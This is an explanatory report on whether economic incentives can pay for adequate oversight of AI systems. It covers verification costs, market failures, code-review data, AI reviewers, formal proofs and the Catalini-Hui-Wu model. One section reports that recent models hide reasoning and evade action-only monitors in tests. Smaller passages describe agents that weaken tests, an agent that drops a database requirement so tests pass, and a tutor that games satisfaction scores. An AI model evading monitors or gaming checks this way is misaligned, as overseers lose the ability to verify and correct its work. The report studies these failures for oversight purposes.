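# Can economic incentives pay for adequate oversight of AI systems that humans cannot fully control?

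## What oversight of AI is, what it costs and who pays

Oversight of an AI system means watching and checking what the system does and, where necessary, stopping or correcting it. Verification is the part of oversight that establishes whether a particular output or action is right and safe. If a software company has an AI system rewrite its billing code, a programmer who reads the new code before it goes live is doing verification. A monitoring program that cuts off the system's access when it opens customer files it does not need provides oversight in the wider sense. Oversight has become pressing with the spread of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running programs, sending messages or spending money.

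The developer is the company that builds a model, and the deployer is the company that puts it to use. Sometimes one company does both. Each earns more by moving quickly and has to pay for oversight out of its earnings, although much of the harm that oversight prevents would fall on other people. Economists, lawyers, insurers and developers disagree about whether markets can pay for enough oversight, either as they are or after law and new institutions have changed them.

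### What oversight consumes

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. All three take up the time of people who know enough to judge the results, and such people are scarce. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Murray describes companies whose AI systems write more code than anyone could audit, and which often ship it anyway.

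Testing is expensive in the same way, since evaluators who want to know how hard a task is must pay skilled people to attempt it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours an attempt, would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour and easily cost a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. Maintaining expertise also costs money. People stay competent to check a kind of work by doing it, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out, but the AI system now does that work for them. A law firm that wants its lawyers to notice a missing clause in an AI-drafted contract may have to pay them to keep drafting some contracts themselves.

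Computing power can replace some of this labour. Companies now commonly use one AI model to monitor another, so the computing bill grows with the amount of work the agents do. This is cheaper than a human reader, but Murray reports that three economists, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, warn that two systems that share assumptions can reinforce each other's errors.

Oversight also costs money when it delays training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Writing those documents takes staff time, and a run that waits for them ties up expensive machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from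 September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Finally, a developer can design a model to be easier to monitor and accept that it will be somewhat less capable. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) describes a design that confines dangerous abilities to separate modules, and estimates that the capability lost in similar approaches is equivalent to only a few percentage points in cost. If that estimate carried over to the largest models, the lost capability would be among the smaller sacrifices that oversight requires.

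Several parties currently pay for oversight. Developers test and monitor their own models, and deployers pay staff to review what the models produce. Taxpayers also contribute through the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. If none of these parties pays for a check that would have prevented an accident, the losses fall on the victims, who may never have used the product.

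### Why control is only partial

Money does not buy complete control of current AI systems, because the available methods are imperfect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) acknowledges that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. Oversight therefore depends heavily on monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well observers can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended.

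Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text that researchers call a chain of thought. This text has been unusually convenient evidence for oversight because a monitor can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that this opportunity was fragile, since further training by reward could make the text less legible. As late as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance on a related point, reporting that models were poor at shaping their written reasoning on request.

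By December, AISI's tests showed that recent models solved harder problems without visible reasoning, could better control what their reasoning showed when told to, and, in weakly defended simulations, more often escaped the notice of a monitor that saw only their actions. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems of about 6 minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the decline in monitorability came faster than they had anticipated.

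This evidence is limited, because the models in the second test were following explicit instructions and AISI has no figure for how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use. AISI still regards monitoring as useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and a study from OpenAI suggests why. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models whose initial training had made them better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Later training by reward, and training on text that other models had produced, could increase models' control over what they did write. The researchers say that measures of unwritten reasoning and of control over written reasoning are both imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together the results suggest that models become harder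 to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

If that is right, the loss is a by-product of the progress that developers sell, and a company that buys the same monitoring next year may get less oversight for its money. Fewer visible accidents would not show that oversight is keeping up. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, notes that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. A deployer's failure rate could then fall while it loses the means to find the remaining failures.

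### The growing length of the work

The tasks that companies can hand to AI agents are getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. Horizons grow about tenfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with a little over threefold at the older one.

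The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

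A time horizon measures what models can do, and companies may be slower to deploy them. It also doesn't measure how long a result takes to check, which for some tasks is a few seconds. But by definition a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, so somebody has to check which results are wrong. Murray observes that firms have so far adopted AI mostly where they can check its output quickly. Longer tasks will move them into work that takes longer to check, and the number of skilled reviewers for that work is not doubling every few months like the time horizon.

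### Why a firm may buy too little

A firm deciding how much checking to buy will weigh the cost against its own expected losses. This can go wrong in ways that economists named long ago. The figures below are made up.

A travel company's AI booking agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $10,000, of which $9,000 would fall on strangers. A check that removes the danger costs $4,000. Society would gain from the check, but the company skips it because it would spare the company only $1,000 of expected harm. The $9,000 is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is left out of its price. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of automating a task and the cost of checking it, and argues that competing deployers are in the same position as the travel company because each counts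 only the liability it faces.

Research into better monitoring has a different problem. It is a public good, meaning that it benefits many people whether or not they paid for it, so too little of it is done. Suppose a new technique would cost $3 million to develop and would be worth $1 million to each of ten developers, all of whom could copy it once it existed. No developer will pay $3 million for a $1 million benefit, and each has reason to wait for the others to pay.

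Buyers who cannot judge quality can drive careful sellers out of the market. For example, a carefully checked coding agent might cost $130 to supply and be worth $150 to a customer, while a careless one costs $80 and is worth $90. A customer who cannot tell them apart, and thinks either equally likely, will offer no more than $120. The careful seller loses money at that price and leaves, so only the careless product remains. Economists call this adverse selection. Outside inspection is the natural remedy, but inspectors cannot always share what they learn. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is understandable, but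 readers still cannot judge the redacted evidence.

Insurance pays for harm, but it can also create moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. A hospital might spend $50,000 a year to have nurses double-check an AI scheduling agent and avoid $80,000 in expected losses. Once a policy covers those losses in full, the hospital saves $50,000 by dropping the double-check, unless the insurer notices.

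Lastly, a firm may be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could order, so the threat of them deters it too little. A start-up with $5 million in assets loses the same $5 million whether its agent does $10 million of damage or $1 billion, so the risk of the larger disaster gives it no extra reason to be careful.

Markets give AI developers some reason to prevent these failures from harming customers, but very little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. If an agent deletes a paying customer's database, the customer can cancel the contract, demand compensation and warn other buyers. The developer loses revenue, so it has a commercial reason to prevent a repeat. This pressure is only partial, since customers may not notice a subtle error or may find it too costly to switch suppliers. Now suppose the agent does its customer's job well but breaks into someone else's computer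 along the way. The computer's owner has no contract to cancel, and the customer may be satisfied. Unless the law, an insurer or bad publicity brings the loss back to the developer, the break-in won't affect its finances.

### How much would be enough

"Adequate" oversight can mean two things. In the economist's sense, it is the level at which one more unit of checking costs society as much as the harm it prevents. Let C(s) be the cost of s units of checking and H(s) the expected harm to everybody that remains. Society does best where C(s) + H(s) is smallest. A firm that bears only a fraction b of the harm will minimize C(s) + b·H(s) instead, so it will check less, because each unit of checking saves it less.

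Suppose an agent would cause $2 million of expected harm a year if nobody checked it, and each reviewer costs $100,000 a year and halves the remaining harm. The first reviewer prevents $1 million of harm, the second $500,000, the third $250,000 and the fourth $125,000. A fifth would prevent only $62,500, so hiring four minimizes the total cost to society. A firm that bears 15% of the harm saves $150,000 with its first reviewer and $75,000 with its second, so it hires only one. This leaves $1 million of expected harm a year, compared with $125,000 with four reviewers.

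The other meaning is a fixed ceiling on catastrophic risk, for instance no more than one chance in a million per year of an accident that kills thousands of people. The firm must keep adding checks until the risk is below the ceiling, even if the last ones cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent. Because monitoring is still so imperfect, checking might never get the risk that low, in which case the firm would not be allowed to deploy the system.

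The first standard works well enough for frequent losses of moderate size, where past cases give a rough estimate of H(s). It is much less useful for tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, because there are few or no past cases and people disagree about what price to put on a catastrophe. A ceiling avoids the need for that price, but somebody still has to set its level and show that a system meets it. A market could conceivably reach the first standard if firms paid for all the harm they caused, but it has no particular tendency to stop at a ceiling.

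There are two broad views on whether incentives can deliver either standard. One is that commercial self-interest will supply the oversight, because customers want reliable work and will pay more to a firm that guarantees it. Catalini, in Murray's article, expects companies to shift from selling software as a service to selling "liability as a service", and expects the profits to go to those that understand the risks well enough to underwrite them. The other view is that self-interest will fall short without new institutions, such as stricter liability, compulsory insurance, outside inspection or agreements between countries. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *An Alien Mind*, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Catalini partly holds both views, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which he co-wrote, describes the flood of unmonitored agents as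 the central market failure of an economy that runs on agents.

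## Checking AI-written software: human reviewers, AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs

Software is the best place to see how much checking firms pay for voluntarily, because AI already writes a large share of it, firms paid people to check code long before that, and the checking leaves records. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before anyone merges it. Researchers can count the pull requests, see who approved them and find those the team later reverted (undid).

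### What happens to review when AI writes the code

The most detailed record is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the firm did not limit engineers' use of the tools. It reached the goal in the tenth month. By then the firm was labeling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

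Compared with early 2025, the firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer handled about twice the load. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which human reviewers left written comments fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

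The share of changes that the firm later reverted stayed flat, and so did the rate of follow-up fixes. This is weak evidence that the firm gave up checks it didn't need. Teams revert changes that break something visibly and soon, so the revert rate misses security holes that nobody has found yet. A flat rate on three times the volume also means about three times as many reverted changes. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests in general (2.6 times against 1.8), although the researchers had no records of whether the bugs were old or new. They also present the review figures as company-wide trends, which other changes at the firm could have influenced.

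Open-source projects provide larger samples with less detail. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review. AI systems alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

Other researchers often cite the 61% figure, but it partly reflects which projects use agents. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the people's. Human reviewers took part in about 30% of cases for both kinds of author. But about a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with less than 2% on people's work. Many of the remaining comments were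 only "thanks" or "done". A developer who launches an agent may, however, read its work carefully without leaving a review on record.

Projects also seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactorings (changes to the structure of code that don't alter its behaviour) and 25% of their bug fixes. The rates for human authors ranged from 8% to 14%. The unreviewed share of agents' changes fell over the period studied. A project with limited reviewing time would sensibly focus on changes where mistakes seem most likely to cause harm, and the differences between types of change roughly fit that. Leaving changes to tests unreviewed may be unwise, though, because an agent that weakens a test makes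 later bugs harder to notice.

AI-written changes do not take longer to merge than others. The same paper found a lower median time to merge for agents' pull requests in every month it covered, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found faster merging on average for every agent it examined, even though four of the five drew more comments than human authors. Reviewing AI-written code does seem to take people more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which Zhong and colleagues counted 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, average review time rose by about 12% once a developer began using AI. Easy tasks and light review probably both contribute to the quick merges, but none of these comparisons can separate their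 effects.

Evidence on defects after merging is similarly mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that Rahman and Shihab found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but that their changes to agents' code more often correct a mistake than adapt the code to a new need.

### Sign-off at Amazon

Failures that hurt a firm's own business can push it back towards human review. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages, including one that blocked checkout and account access for six hours, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes internal documents obtained by the Financial Times, including a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The article also reports that Amazon would now require a senior engineer to approve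 AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune that only one of the incidents involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval (Rogelberg 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon said that in the one AI-related incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. Wharton nevertheless writes that Amazon introduced additional senior reviews, so it is unclear whether the reported rule ever took effect.

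If the leaked documents describe the plan correctly, Amazon responded as the theory of incentives predicts. The lost orders were Amazon's own, so it had a reason to spend its most expensive engineers' time on preventing more losses. Sign-off might not have prevented the wiki incident, though, because a senior engineer might have trusted the same page.

### How many errors reviewers catch

We can't tell from these records how many errors reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many errors the changes contained. To find out, researchers would have to plant known errors in AI-written code and count how many reviewers report. If they also randomly assigned some reviewers to receive a bonus for each error found, to answer by name for later failures, or to have twice as long, they could learn whether money, accountability or time makes people more accurate. The field studies did none of this,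 so they don't show how much an hour of human review improves safety.

The experiment needn't be expensive. Telling a catch rate of 70% from one of 80% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 300 planted errors in each group. A large software firm could slip these into its ordinary review queue over a few months and remove them before they went live.

At the company in He and colleagues' study, reviewers left comments in an average of about three reviews a month each, even as the load doubled. This suggests that attention was the limit, and that giving reviewers more time might help. Hiring more reviewers will be harder if AI takes over the entry-level work through which people learn to review, a problem Catalini calls the "missing junior loop" in Murray's article.

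The firm's incentives also favoured speed. Its target counted merged pull requests, so shipping a change raised the figure that management watched, while spending an afternoon finding a flaw in one did not. A sign-off rule that makes reviewers accountable may not correct this, because a reviewer can satisfy it with one click. About half of the company's pull requests received an approval without comment, both before and after the target was introduced. Some of those reviewers will have read the change closely and had no comments, but the record doesn't distinguish them from any who barely read it.

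### AI reviewers

The obvious way to save human attention is to have another AI model review the code. Prices for AI review are hard to find, but the same company's spending on AI coding gives a sense of scale. In April 2026 it spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and developers averaged about 44 pull requests each, or roughly $19 a change. That was more than ten times the figure for the previous July, so AI labour isn't necessarily getting cheaper per change. Reviewing a change with AI should usually cost less than writing it with AI. By comparison, half an hour of review by an engineer who costs $100 an hour comes to $50.

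The quality of AI reviewers is harder to judge, because the best figures measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. In its first update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 suspected serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Experts, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them and found that about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. These are good results for a bug-finder, but a buyer of oversight also needs to know the catch rate, the share of all real flaws that the model finds. A reviewer that correctly reports one flaw and misses 99 others has perfect precision but a catch rate of 1%.

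Experts had reviewed only about 28% of the serious Glasswing findings when Anthropic published the figures. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), which draws on work with security teams, likewise reports that running many searches at once is now straightforward and that the bottleneck has moved to confirming, ranking and fixing the findings. Cheap AI review can therefore increase a firm's demand for skilled people.

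A more basic worry is that the model checking the code may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how far models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the paper's measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

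Suppose two models each answer 90% of true-or-false questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 91% of the time, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

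The researchers then had models judge other models' answers. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, marked about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, beyond what the models' accuracy justified. They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. The experiments tested question-answering with models that are now old, so they don't establish how strongly errors overlap in code review today. But the errors probably overlap because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, which is also true for code.

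The benefit to a firm of adding AI reviewers depends heavily on how often they miss the same bugs. If two reviewers each miss a share m of bugs, the share that both miss is m² + κ·m(1 − m), where κ is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for identical ones. If each misses 20% of 1,000 bugs, 40 bugs get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, 120 when κ is 0.5, and 200 when their mistakes are identical, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Buying the reviewer from a different developer than the model that wrote the code should help, though less so if all leading models are converging. The reviewer also can't rely on the writing model's recorded reasoning to expose a mistake, because more of models' reasoning is now hidden. In Duma and colleagues' sample, AI systems were the only reviewers of 59% of the agents' pull requests that received any review.

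### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification avoids this problem because the final check is mechanical. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or never do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof, in a machine-readable language, that the program meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker tests every step and rejects the whole proof if one fails. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

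Cost has kept this method rare. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The same page describes how Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the size of the result. No human team could read that many lines, but nobody needs to if the program that checks the proofs is sound.

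The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs such tests on open-source software. Fuzzing can only sample the possible inputs, because there are about 18 billion billion inputs of just eight bytes, and a tester trying a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic restated the tests as theorems, one for each of 239 entry points (the places where a test feeds data into a library). Each theorem states that the compiled program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, in some cases after patching bugs, and a checker called Rocq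 accepted them. The work took a few weeks.

A few weeks for 123 libraries is far less work than 20 person-years for one kernel, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says, which is much stronger than proving that it never crashes. A library that returns the wrong answer without crashing would pass Anthropic's theorems. The theorems also cover only the chosen entry points, on a single-threaded program, in a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most servers use other processors, and a proof about code compiled for one kind doesn't automatically carry over to another. Claude could not prove some of the targets, and Anthropic is publishing only the specifications for those.

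*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google has since proved richer properties, namely security guarantees of the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs apply to the existing machine code. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that readers must trust or check themselves. Checking those lines, one for every 250 lines of proof, would still take a specialist 130 hours at an assumed 200 lines an hour.

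The people who read those lines have a difficult job, because a specification can be clear and still leave out what matters. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed every test, and a proof based on the same incomplete requirements would have succeeded too. Lorica also describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. That guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it, so someone also has to think of requiring that the files get smaller.

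Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they are probably right. They grant that formal verification finds bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model formalize one of Anthropic's software kits and got 16 pull requests with fixes from a couple of short prompts. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about formal verification, but is little reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people use the term to mean so many different things.

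AI can draft specifications too. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarizes research, reports a test in which Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems. Under a stricter scoring method, the figure was 81.3%. The gap shows that deciding whether a specification is valid takes judgment. A model that misunderstands the task could also write a faulty program and a specification that matches it.

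Proofs help with two of the market failures described earlier. A buyer who can't judge code can still run a proof checker, so a careful seller can demonstrate quality that the buyer could not otherwise see, provided the buyer understands what has been proved. And because anyone can reuse a published proof of an open-source library, one payment protects every user, but no single user has much reason to fund this public good. Anthropic and Theorem did the work for these 123 libraries, and both have verification tools or models to promote. Other maintainers cannot count on such a sponsor, particularly since a change to the code can require a new proof.

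### Which check a firm would buy

A firm choosing between these methods will compare the price of a check with the losses it prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of AI-written changes contain a serious error, and that each error that goes live costs the firm L dollars. Human review costs $50 a change and catches 80% of errors. AI review costs $2 and catches 50%. In a mixed option, an AI model reviews every change and people also review a random tenth. This costs an average of $7 a change and catches 54% of errors (the 50% that the model catches, plus 80% of those it missed in the sampled tenth). The expected cost per change is the price of the check plus 2% of L times the share of errors missed.

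| Option | Cost per change | If L = $500 | If L = $5,000 | If L = $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.02 L | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| AI review, human sample of 10% | $7 + 0.0092 L | $12 | $53 | $467 |
| Human review of everything | $50 + 0.004 L | $52 | $70 | $250 |

Skipping review is cheapest when an error would cost the firm less than about $650. The mixed option is cheapest from there to about $8,300, and above that it is cheapest to have a person read every change. A six-hour website outage would cost a company far more than $8,300, so any change that could cause one falls in the top range. A typo on an internal page would cost far less than $650.

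The thresholds depend heavily on the catch rates, which firms mostly don't know. If the reviewing model shares the writing model's blind spots and catches only 30% of errors, human review becomes the cheapest option once an error costs about $4,800. A firm that still assumed a 50% catch rate would keep using the mixed option for errors costing $6,000 and lose money. Human reviewers checking a sample of changes should discover the mistake, but slowly. A team making 1,000 changes a month would have about 20 serious errors a month. Even if the reviewing model missed half of them, the human reviewers would find fewer than ten of the missed errors in a year.

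L also counts only the firm's own losses. Suppose the firm bears 15% of the harm from an error and outsiders bear the rest. Human review is worth buying for society as a whole once an error does about $8,300 of harm, but the firm won't buy it until the total reaches about $55,000. Cheaper checks shrink this gap but don't close it. If AI cut the price of equally good full review from $50 to $20, and the sampled tenth became cheaper in the same way, the firm would start buying full review at about $20,500 of total harm, while society would want it at about $3,100.

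The comparison is much less useful for catastrophic errors. In this example, even with full human review, one change in 250 goes live with a serious error, so a firm that makes 1,000 changes a month would release four such changes every month. To stay under a fixed limit on risk, the firm would have to combine several kinds of check that miss different errors, or prove the most dangerous parts of the program correct.

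## The verification-cost model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a February 2026 working paper by Christian Catalini of MIT, Xiang Hui of Washington University in St. Louis and Jane Wu of UCLA, compares the cost of checking work with the loss from leaving it unchecked, for every kind of work. It is the fullest statement of the worry that companies will deploy AI faster than anyone can oversee it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work, although Catalini, Hui and Wu consider the exact definition a distraction. They argue that once AI agents do such work cheaply, the scarce resource will be people who can tell whether the agents did it properly.

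### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

In the model, the cost of having an agent do a task is

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H is the complexity of the task, measured by how many different things someone would have to measure to do it well. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge such as published research, and K_IP is proprietary knowledge such as a company's own records of unusual cases. If H is 1,000, computing power is 10 and total knowledge is 10, the agent costs $10. Doubling the computing power lowers this to $5, and doubling the knowledge as well lowers it to $2.50. The cost keeps falling because computing power and knowledge are both growing.

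The cost of checking the result is

c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

Here w is the hourly wage of the expert who checks the work, and t_fb is the feedback latency, the time before events reveal whether it was right. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, while an investor may wait ten years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. S_nm is the expert's experience, and "nm" stands for "non-measurable" because this is judgment that nobody has yet turned into rules or data. Catalini, Hui and Wu divide t_fb by S_nm because a veteran can often foresee the outcome.

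This second formula does not include computing power, so faster machines don't lower the cost of checking. Hiring a more experienced expert may not lower it either. If wages rise faster than experience does, the most experienced people are the most expensive checkers even though they work fastest.

### The four zones of work

The verification budget, B, is the most a firm will spend on checking a task. If checking would cost more than B, the firm either deploys the work unchecked or doesn't deploy it. An agent can profitably take over a task if c_A is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it, and the firm can afford to check the result if c_H is below B. These two conditions sort all work into four zones.

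| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs more than B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Agent is more expensive than a person** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Fixing a short piece of well-tested code belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone. Repairing an old pipe is artisan work, because robots struggle with it but anyone can see whether the leak has stopped. Reconciling two feuding departments is in the Pure Tacit Zone, because agents can't do it and nobody can tell for years whether it worked. Catalini, Hui and Wu worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone. One of their examples of hidden failure is an AI tutor that earns high satisfaction scores by handing out answers, while the pupils learn little.

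The verifiable share, s_v, is the proportion of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. The measurability gap, Δm, is the proportion of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the proportion that people can afford to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge that the gap, though central to their paper, can be a poor measure of the danger. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents can do 60 cheaply, people can afford to check 70, and both are true of 40. The gap is then minus 10, even though 20 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check.

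If computing power grew until agents were cheap for all 100 tasks, the Runaway Risk Zone would grow from 20 tasks to 30, and the Safe Industrial Zone from 40 to 70. The safe zone would shrink only if checking became more expensive or budgets fell.

### Two tasks at one company

Suppose a software company can have an agent do either of two jobs for $20. One is to fix a small bug. Tests show within 0.1 hour whether the fix works, and the programmer who checks it earns $150 an hour and has an experience level of 1. Checking costs 150 × 0.1 / 1, or $15. The company would pay up to $50, so it checks the fix.

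The other job is to rewrite the system that pays the company's suppliers. Mistakes show up only over 40 hours of operation, and checking requires a specialist who earns $300 an hour and has an experience level of 2. The check costs 300 × 40 / 2, or $6,000, but the company has budgeted only $500 for it.

The company may well deploy the rewrite without the check. Suppose the rewrite is worth $10,000 to the company, and the expected harm from deploying it unchecked is $8,000. Most of that harm falls on suppliers who are paid late. The company bears only $500 of it, which is why its budget is so small. It earns $9,480 if it deploys unchecked, and $3,980 if it pays $6,000 for a check that removes the danger completely. It therefore skips the check, although the check would have prevented $8,000 of expected harm for $6,000.

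If the law makes the company pay for all the harm, its verification budget rises to $8,000. Deploying unchecked would earn only $1,980, so it hires the specialist and earns $3,980.

Even a fully liable company would not always pay for a check. If the rewrite were worth only $3,000, the company would lose money with or without the specialist, so it would drop the project. If the expected harm were $4,000 in total, the company would deploy the rewrite unchecked and pay the damages. This would also be better for society, because the check costs more than the expected harm. So some tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone are not worth paying to check, at least by the economist's standard of adequate oversight.

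The company could also bring the cost of checking the rewrite within its original $500 budget by shortening the wait for feedback. A tool that exposed payment errors within three hours would cut that cost to $450.

### Why deployers check too little

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that this problem affects deployers in general, and they give a short proof in a footnote. Each deployer chooses an amount of checking effort, v, and stops when

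κ′(v) = ϑ × (1 − τ) × L_a × ∂s_v/∂V

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right side, τ is alignment, or how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people want, on a scale from 0 to 1. L_a is the amount of work that agents do, and the last term is how much the verifiable share rises when the total effort of all deployers, V, goes up. The product of these three terms is the harm that a little more effort prevents, and ϑ is the fraction of that harm that the deployer has to bear.

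A social planner, who chooses for society as a whole, would count all the harm, so ϑ would be 1. A deployer that bears less of the harm stops adding verification sooner, like the firm that bore 15% of it and hired one reviewer when four would have been best for society. In the paper's notation, v^NE < v^SP, where SP stands for social planner and NE for Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no deployer would gain by changing its own choice.

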